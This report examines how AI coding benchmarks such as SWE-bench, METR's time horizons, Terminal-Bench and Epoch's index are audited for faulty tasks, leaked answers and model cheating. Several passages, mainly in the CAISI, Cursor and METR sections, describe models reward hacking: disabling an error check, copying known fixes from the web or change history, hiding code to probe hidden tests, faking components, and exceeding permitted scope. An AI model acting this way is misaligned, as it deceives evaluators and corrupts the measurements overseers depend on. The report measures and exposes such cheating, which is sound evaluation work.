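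Adding tasks helped only briefly. On the original set, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 11 times the bottom. METR released a larger set on January 29, 2026, which cut that ratio by more than half. But when METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart 22 days later, on February 20, the interval for this new best model was about as wide as Opus 4.5's had been on the original set. In its progress report that month, METR wrote that the expanded set was "now nearly saturated".

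Choices in the analysis also matter more as a model gets close to the limit. When METR corrected its curve fitting in March, the change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less, according to Barry's note. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. With so few failures on long tasks to constrain the curve, the estimate depended more on the curve's assumed shape.

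On May 8, 2026, METR published a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the next model also scored 16 hours or more, the chart could not show which of the two was better.

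## Auditing a benchmark for faulty tasks, leaked answers and cheating

A faulty test can fail a model that has done the task correctly, and a model that has found the answer somewhere can pass without doing the task at all. An audit looks for both kinds of error. Checking every run by hand would take too long, so auditors usually start with the most suspicious results:

1. Collect the tasks that strong models keep failing, along with passes that look too good, such as a solution that meets a requirement the task description never mentions.
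2. Compare each task's description with its tests and with the human fix.
3. Have several engineers judge the task independently, then settle their disagreements.
4. Question models about the tasks without showing them the code, to find out which solutions they remember.
5. Read the records of successful runs to see how the agent got its answer.

### Tests that reject correct code

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

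In 49 of these, the tests were too strict. One task asks for a change to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, so that it reads the notes that say what type of value a variable holds. The human developer wrote a new function for this called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem another way fails with an import error.

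Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for more than the description asked. In one SymPy task, the human developer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The last seven tasks had various other faults.

OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave the share as 59.4%, but that is the share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The true share for the whole benchmark may be higher than 16.4%, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Its choice of tasks also made it unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass, because o3 would have passed them.

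If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was below that limit, but later scores exceeded it. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called "extremely difficult or impossible". Either many of the faults were less serious than the engineers thought, or newer models have information about the tasks that isn't in the descriptions.

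### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In the audit, published in July 2026, an automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran tests on the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In another review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

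The two reviews were not fully independent. The engineers could read the filter's analysis after forming their own opinion, and both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so neither would have found faults among the other 445.

Many tasks had strict tests and incomplete descriptions, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others had misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. These faults all make models look worse than they are.

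Lax tests have the opposite effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache, which stores data so that a program can fetch it again quickly. The tests checked only what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

By the time of OpenAI's audit, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. Some of those passes must have been on broken tasks. If f is the share of broken tasks and s is the pass rate, sound tasks can contribute at most 1 − f to the score, so broken ones contribute at least

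s − (1 − f)

This is 7.7 percentage points using the agents' count and 14.4 using the engineers' count. The true figures are probably higher, because the formula assumes that the model passed every sound task.

Lax tests can explain only part of this. They were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, at least 4 to 5 points must have come from tasks with other faults, mostly tasks that a correct solution could fail. A model can pass such a task by guessing what the tests require from the style of the surrounding code, by reproducing the human fix from its training data, or by looking up the fix while working on the task.

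Scale AI later reviewed its benchmark with another company, Reflection AI. In October 2026 Dan and colleagues reported that they had repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This is about twice OpenAI's estimate, but more than half of the changes were to the grading programs and test environments. In 212 tasks (29%), the main problem was in the description or the tests, a share very close to OpenAI's estimate.

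A small omission in a task's description can make capable systems fail. In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". No system solved the task until an engineer added to the description that the ".app" ending should be removed. All five systems in the comparison then solved it.

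### Answers remembered from training

Contamination means a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed it on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests require an option called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added this option around version 4.1.

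Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score had risen by 6 points in the six months before the audit, so memory could account for the whole rise. This is an upper limit, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by guessing well.

OpenAI tested whether other models had also memorized the tasks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns per task to get the model to reproduce them. A second AI model judged how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself.

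GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini could all reproduce original fixes. GPT-5.2 was given only a task's number and part of a sentence from its description, yet it wrote out the check that the human developer had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced another fix from the task number alone. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of this, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

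The questioning proved that answers had leaked, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized. Even that number would not show how much memorization raises the score, since a model might be able to solve a task without having memorized it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect by disguising the code. They changed names throughout each project (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered functions, and rewrote the task description and some of the code without changing what the program did. The pass rates of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points.

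Chen's team also disguised tasks created after the models' release, to check whether the disguise simply made the code harder to work with. Agents took more steps to solve these tasks, but their pass rates did not fall. This is good evidence that familiarity with the code had raised the scores on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the models were small or older, such as GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.1, so the effect on the best current models may be different.

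Another approach is to work out which tasks a model has probably seen and leave them out. Most companies don't publish their training data, so Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, first test whether a model has seen a project at all. They pick lines that appear repeatedly in the project but rarely elsewhere, give the model the beginning and count how often it produces the exact next word. The chance of getting at least k out of n right without having seen the project is

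p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n−i), summed from i = k to i = n

where P₀ is the chance of guessing one word correctly. If P₀ is 0.1, a model has only about a 1% chance of getting 6 or more out of 20, so a result like that suggests it has seen the project. The next step is to check whether the human fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If so, the model has probably seen the fix.

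When Wu and colleagues removed such tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the pass rates of the ten best leaderboard entries fell by more than a fifth on tasks that take a developer one to four hours. The effect shrank from 40% for entries from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. Newer models may have memorized just as many fixes but depend on them less, because they can solve most of the tasks without them.

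A simpler check is to compare a model's solution with the human one. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports low similarity between them on two of its sets of tasks, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely. But a model can reuse the idea behind a memorized fix in different code, and two programmers can independently write the same short fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) instead proposes running the model several times in separate sessions, on the theory that memorized answers vary less than ones the model works out.

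### Answers found during the test

A model that never saw a task's solution in training may still find it while working on the task. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, distinguished this from gaming the grader, where an agent passes the tests without doing the task. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

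CAISI found that GPT-4o gamed the grader in a security test. The model was supposed to exploit a particular flaw that would put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data, and the grading program accepted the result because the server had stopped responding. In a SWE-bench Verified task, o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that triggered an error check, but it disabled the check.

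CAISI found few successful cases of cheating in its records. Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it found two that o3 passed by looking up newer code and five that o4-mini passed with code written to satisfy the tests.

Newer models cheat far more. The coding company Cursor had an AI model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's change history, which came with the task.

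Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and reran the test. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but that model's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Tasks where Opus had retrieved the answer made up about 55 percentage points of its original score, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so, which means it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Scale AI found something similar on the same benchmark. A frontier model had copied 351 solutions from GitHub, and 237 of those tasks still counted as solved with GitHub blocked. The share of runs that involve cheating can therefore be much larger than the amount cheating adds to the score.

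Cheating can still distort the measured rate of progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, the score rose from 76.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91.2% for Opus 4.8, both at their highest effort setting. With access restricted, it rose from 76.1% to 82.0%. About 60% of the apparent gain disappeared because the older model had hardly benefited from open access. Jain found smaller gaps between open and restricted scores for GPT models, so cheating can also change which company's model scores higher.

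A jump on a single benchmark is one warning sign. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company became suspicious when its model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose suddenly but its scores on other tests did not. The model had been searching the change history. Removing that history was easy, but Poolside then found other forms of reward hacking, and repairing the benchmark could not prevent all of them.

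Benchmark operators have begun to require evidence of how agents pass. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, requires a record of every successful run and gives a score of zero if the agent found the solution online. Dan and colleagues also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the project. With internet access blocked, some agents had faked a software component they could not download, and the old grading setup would have accepted the fake.

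### The model METR could not measure

METR's time horizons depend on automatic grading too. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs that may involve cheating, which several people then review. METR counts a run as a failure if the agent exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task forbids.

This works well if cheating is rare. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

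| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Counting the runs as failures assumes the model could not have done the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

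METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other test results supplied by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR said this had not changed its conclusions.

The Cursor results suggest that 11.3 hours may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task can often solve it honestly. But METR's longest tasks are harder than most of those in SWE-bench Pro, so the proportion of cheated tasks that a model could solve honestly may not be the same.

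Other models had also cheated on METR's long tasks. According to Metavert, METR judged in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that in these runs the agent "had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated".

Suppose a model appears to solve 60% of eight-hour tasks but cheats in 16% of those successes. Without the cheating, its success rate is about 50%, which gives it an eight-hour horizon. If the cheating went unnoticed and the model's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, its measured horizon would be about 13 hours. METR removes the cheating it detects, so only undetected cases inflate its published figures.

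More capable models do not necessarily cheat more. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their permitted scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, while its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. Cursor saw more attempts to cheat when it told agents to keep working without stopping. Two models' scores may therefore differ because one cheats more readily or because its instructions encouraged cheating.

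### Training for METR's tasks

A company can also raise its model's time horizon, even if the model doesn't cheat, by training it on material similar to METR's tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of the tasks lasting about 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, so a company could generate similar exercises or buy them from a data supplier.

The essay did not accuse any company of doing this deliberately. OpenAI had openly targeted both skills for its coding models, and companies have good commercial reasons to target them. An author of METR's original paper replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of their own list of reasons people overrate the time horizon.

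An audit of individual runs would not detect this kind of training, because the model really does the tasks. The error comes from assuming that it would do equally well on other work of the same length. METR keeps some of its tasks private, but this does not prevent practice on similar problems. A better check is to compare results with and without the public tasks, as Barry did for Claude Opus 4.6.

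### Corrections that raise and lower the score

Scores come out too low when tests are too strict or task descriptions are vague, and too high when answers leak, tests are too lax or models cheat. These errors partly cancel out, so subtracting the share of broken tasks from a score won't correct it.

The revised version of SWE-bench Pro corrects for most of these problems. Dan and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks, dropped 89 they couldn't use and blocked access to the answers. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the remaining 642 tasks, or 99.4%. Anthropic had reported 79.2% for the same model on the original benchmark.

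Dropping the 89 tasks explains part of the difference. But even if Opus 5 had failed all of them, it would have solved 87% of the original 731, about 8 points more than Anthropic reported. The original benchmark's faults probably lowered this model's score more than leaked answers raised it. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests may have used different scaffolds and effort settings. The new score may also include solutions that Opus 5 remembered from training, which blocking internet access does not prevent.

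### Did OpenAI have an interest in retiring the tests?

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, The Decoder suggested that the company may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better, especially developers of open models.

The case is stronger for SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored only 31 points on it, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the change history. Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. OpenAI published its criticism of SWE-bench Pro the following month.

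Some other critics also had commercial interests. Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, had reported in May that Claude was reading the answers in SWE-bench Pro's change history, according to VentureBeat.

But OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro only five months before its audit, and it used its own GPT-5.2 as an example of contamination. The best support for its findings comes from Scale AI, which had the most to lose from criticism of SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's engineers found faulty descriptions or tests in about the same share of tasks, and the company confirmed that a model had copied hundreds of solutions.

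## Replacing a benchmark and keeping the record continuous

Claude Opus 5 solved almost all of the repaired SWE-bench Pro, so better models can score only slightly higher. When a benchmark reaches this point, researchers can write harder or longer tasks, revise the benchmark under a new version number, keep adding recent tasks, keep the tasks private, or grade more than whether the code passes. All of these changes interrupt the record, because scores from before and after aren't directly comparable.

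### Rebuilding whole programs

Like METR's week-long tasks, MirrorCode replaces short jobs with much longer ones. Epoch AI developed it with METR and announced it in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original with any input and see the output, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the 25 programs include pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code.

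To solve a task, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Agents never see about a third of these tests, so they can't pass by storing a table of answers. Epoch AI also grades the code on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, which stops an agent from calling the program it was supposed to rebuild.

One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly they failed, though Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The top of that range is about three doublings above the bottom, or a year of progress at four months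 per doubling. Even a clear success on such a task is therefore little help in determining a model's exact time horizon.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, at launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. Across all the models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Import AI called the benchmark "perhaps a little too easy".

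Long tasks are also expensive to run. One attempt took 19 days and cost $2,600. For its regular leaderboard, Epoch AI drops the small programs and gives each model three attempts at each of 15 programs in each of two programming languages, or 90 attempts in total. Each attempt has a limit of seven days and 10 billion tokens. With only 15 programs, a score near 50% can have a standard error of 13 points, however many attempts the model gets at each program. The leaderboard scores can't be compared with the launch scores because the programs and token limits are different.

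The original programs are open source, so models may have memorized parts of them. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they apparently had memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have helped.

### Terminal-Bench from version 1.0 to 4.0

Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, has kept its name while most of its content has changed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the versions and their dates:

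| Version | Released | Tasks | What changed | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder set of tasks | Under 65% in the paper that introduced it |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks in seven fields | 34.4% at launch (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, about 20 revised | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

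Terminal-Bench 2.1 was needed partly because some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed. Other tasks gave agents too little time or memory, or had instructions that didn't match the tests. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that the repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 12.1%. Anyone who compared its new score with another model's old one would have mistaken that increase for an improvement in coding ability.

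Version 3.0 separates the best models more clearly. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on 3.0. The lead also grew relative to the chance variation in the two scores, from about 0.8 standard errors to about 1.7, even though the new version has fewer tasks. Grok 4.5 went from slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 to 3.3 points behind it on 3.0, perhaps partly because its small lead was due to chance.

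For version 4.0, the team removed only two tasks for saturation, meaning that every model in the latest generation, including the smaller ones, solved them five times out of five. It removed two others because their solutions had become public, two because models refused to attempt them, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

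These changes altered the ranking. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. On version 4.0, Snorkel AI lists Sol at 37.3% and Fable 5 at 44.5%. The models were the same, but the effort settings may have been different.

Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show which scores remain comparable. A change in the first number means the tasks or the agents' working conditions are different, so everyone has to run the models again. A change in the second number affects only the grading, so the team can regrade the files that agents produced earlier. A change in the third number leaves old scores valid. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* already lists a version 4.1, which by this rule requires regrading but no new runs.

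Running the models again is the main cost of a new version. Snorkel AI lists the cost of a full run for 22 of the 23 models on the version 4.0 leaderboard, and these costs total about $80,000. Readers can also use the costs to compare models with similar pass rates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, but Astra's run cost $3,300 and Sol's cost $600.

### Recent tasks and private code

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that appeared after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, records when each problem was published, so evaluators can score a model on later problems only. But they test different models on different problems, so a lower score may just mean that recent contests were harder.

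The same difficulty arises with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because models might have seen the older flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws dated June to August 2026, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39%. Some of the 61-point drop may come from memory and some from harder tasks. To separate the two, OpenAI could test a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If that model also scored much lower on the newer set, that would show the newer set is harder.

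New tasks also go out of date, because each generation of models may have trained on more of the period the tasks come from. Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI's test of more demanding software work, uses changes that open-source projects accepted after February 2026, according to mpt.solutions' *Maintainability is the last mile and it doesn't benchmark away*. Snorkel AI keeps half of the 100 tasks private, which protects them for longer.

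Other tests use code that was never public. For Real-SWE, Specific Labs licensed code from businesses and built tasks from problems those businesses' engineers had worked on, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in September, with a score of 38.8%.

Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and scaffold, running each one eight times per task, for a total of 640 scored runs. Repeated runs show how consistently a model does these ten tasks, but not how it would do on ten others. The standard error from the choice of tasks could be as large as 15 points. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for faults. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro only because Scale AI had published 731 of the benchmark's tasks.

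### Grading more than the tests

Most coding benchmarks need detailed instructions, because a fixed set of tests can reject a good solution that the designers didn't expect. Senior SWE-Bench instead gives agents the kind of short request an engineer would get, which describes the result but not how to achieve it. Snorkel AI has a second AI agent write tests suited to each submitted solution, following instructions from experts. An AI judge also compares the code with the existing project and a reference solution to assess whether the change is as small as it could be, the approach is sound, and the code is tidy and fits the project's style.

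On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with working solutions to 61.8% of the tasks, but its solutions also satisfy the judge of code quality on only 39.3% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra is second on both measures, with 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working solutions fail on quality. The stricter measure leaves more room for future models to improve, but it doesn't show which of these two is better, because a gap of 2.5 points on 100 tasks is well within the noise.

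The drawback is that the score now depends on another AI model, which grades the solutions. El Filali and Bedar warn that such a grader's biases and mistakes carry over into the results. If the designers later switch to a better grader, they also have to regrade the old solutions. Otherwise, lower scores from a stricter grader will look like a decline in coding ability.

### How hard should a new test be?

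El Filali and Bedar recommend that frontier models start between 0.1% and 10%, drawing on advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench. Press goes further and suggests a "-200%" mindset, which means writing questions so hard that models three times as good would still score zero.

Few new tests start that low. *GDPx*, a November 2026 test by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, covers 11 fields including software engineering, and its best model scored 12%. Terminal-Bench 3.0 and MirrorCode started much higher. At the rates calculated earlier, from 0.14 to 0.32 in log-odds a month, a new test would last this long:

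| Best score at launch | Example | Months to reach 90%, fast rate | Months to reach 90%, slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | MirrorCode | 6 | 14 |
| 34% | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 9 | 20 |
| 12% | GDPx | 13 | 30 |
| 1% | | 21 | 49 |
| 0.1% | | 28 | 65 |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is so far within this range. The best score rose from 44.5% for Claude Fable 5, released in June, to 64.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, a gain of 0.24 log-odds a month. At that pace, the best score would reach 90% in spring 2027.

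A test that every model fails lasts longest, but it can't yet rank the models or show progress. A model that fails all 100 tasks on a benchmark could still have a true success rate of almost 3%, because a model that good would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 1% would usually solve zero or one, so the two could get the same score even if the first succeeded almost three times as often.

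A score of zero can also mean that the tasks are impossible. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that no task in the benchmark remained unsolved after the repairs. Newer models may partly explain this, but designers can't tell a hard task from a broken one until somebody solves it. A human solution helps, but it doesn't prove that the instructions contain everything an outsider would need.

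Another option is to mix easy and hard tasks. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the design of AI tests, describes the trade-off. A test with 1,000 questions of about equal difficulty can detect small differences between models, but only near that level. Varying the difficulty widely makes the test work for a much wider range of models, but few questions suit any one of them and the scores are noisier. MirrorCode mixes difficulties in this way. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs and none rebuilt the largest, so at launch the differences in their scores came mostly from the programs in between.

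### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, too soon for any of them to cover a long period. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* writes as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

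C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The log-odds of a model's score equal α(C − D), so dividing them by α gives C − D, the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose models A and B took an old test, and models B and C took a new one. Both tests have a slope of 0.1, to keep the arithmetic simple.

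1. Set A's capability at 100. It scored 50% on the old test, so the old test's difficulty is also 100.
2. B scored 88% on the old test, which is log-odds of 2. Dividing by 0.1 puts B 20 points above the test, at 120.
3. B scored only 27% on the new test, which is log-odds of −1. The new test is therefore 10 points above B, at 130.
4. C scored 62% on the new test, which is log-odds of 0.5. That puts C 5 points above the test, at 135.

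| Model | Capability | Old test (difficulty 100) | New test (difficulty 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 5% predicted |
| B | 120 | 88% | 27% |
| C | 135 | 97% predicted | 62% |

A and C are now 35 points apart, although they never took the same test. The comparison between them depends on B. If B had by chance scored 22% on the new test instead of 27%, the new test and model C would both move up by almost 3 points.

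The example also assumes that the slopes are known. If the new test's slope were 0.2, C would be only 7.5 points above B instead of 15. Detecting such an error requires at least two models that took both tests. If A also took the new test and scored 5%, A and B would be about 2 log-odds apart on both tests, which would confirm that the slopes are the same. Researchers who retire a benchmark should therefore run several old models on its replacement, preferably ones that score well away from 0% and 100% on both.

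Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with the noise in each benchmark. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI calculates the software-engineering version by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculating the models' capabilities from their software scores alone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives software values of 164 for GPT-6 Astra and 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 in autumn 2026. Astra was ahead on the general index, at 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. By November, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, had taken the top two places on the general index.

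### What a three-point lead means

Fable 5.1's software value of 167 means it does as well on software benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with 167 on the general index. The effect of its three-point lead over Astra on a given test depends on the test's slope. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.08 to WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems, and 0.21 to ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model three points ahead of one that scores 50% would be expected to score 56% on a test with WeirdML's slope and 65% on a test with ARC-AGI's.

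The lead is also uncertain. On the general index, Epoch AI gives o3 a value of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and the software values depend on fewer benchmarks. Astra and Fable 5.1 are practically tied on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 58.2% and 57.9%, while Astra is about two points ahead on Senior SWE-Bench. A real difference is plausible because Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found, before either model came out, that most generations of Claude models had done better on software than on the general index.

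A point is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80, because the scale has no natural zero. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that still held, a gain of 3 points would mean a horizon about 1.5 times as long. This relationship has only been observed for the general index, and it may not hold for later models or for the software version.

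The software values can't show how fast coding ability is growing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that they are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Even if models had improved twice as fast at programming as at everything else, the long-term trend in the software values would look the same. The values can still show when ability jumps suddenly or when one company's models are unusually good at software.

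Refitting the index with new data can also change a model's value even if its own scores stay the same, so comparisons should use values published at the same time. The values depend on the choice of data too. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent version, used more benchmarks, left out eight that humans find easy, and treated each effort setting as a separate model. Its values differ from Epoch AI's even though both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

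A single scale works only if models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, which they mostly do. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every pair ranked the models in the same order. The correlation between a benchmark and the index was typically 0.90, but for one it was 0.46, so a high index score doesn't guarantee a good result on every kind of task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on the index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

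## Comparing benchmark gains with real software work

Companies that pay for AI want finished software, and most of their work comes without the hidden tests or recorded human completion times used in benchmarks. Researchers have tested whether AI's usefulness has grown as fast as its scores by having maintainers review AI-written patches, timing developers at work, counting how often agents finish the jobs people give them, and setting tasks that only an expert can judge. AI does worse on nearly all of these measures than on benchmarks, but it is less clear whether it is also improving more slowly.

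### Would maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

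Reviewers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had accepted every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

Of the 475 attempts by the five models, 265 (56%) passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have merged only about 21%, or 31% after the adjustment. METR estimated the average gap between the two adjusted scores at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even allowing for inconsistent reviewers, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

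Some of those patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. The reasons for rejection also show progress that a single score would hide. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

The evidence for a difference in growth is much weaker. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

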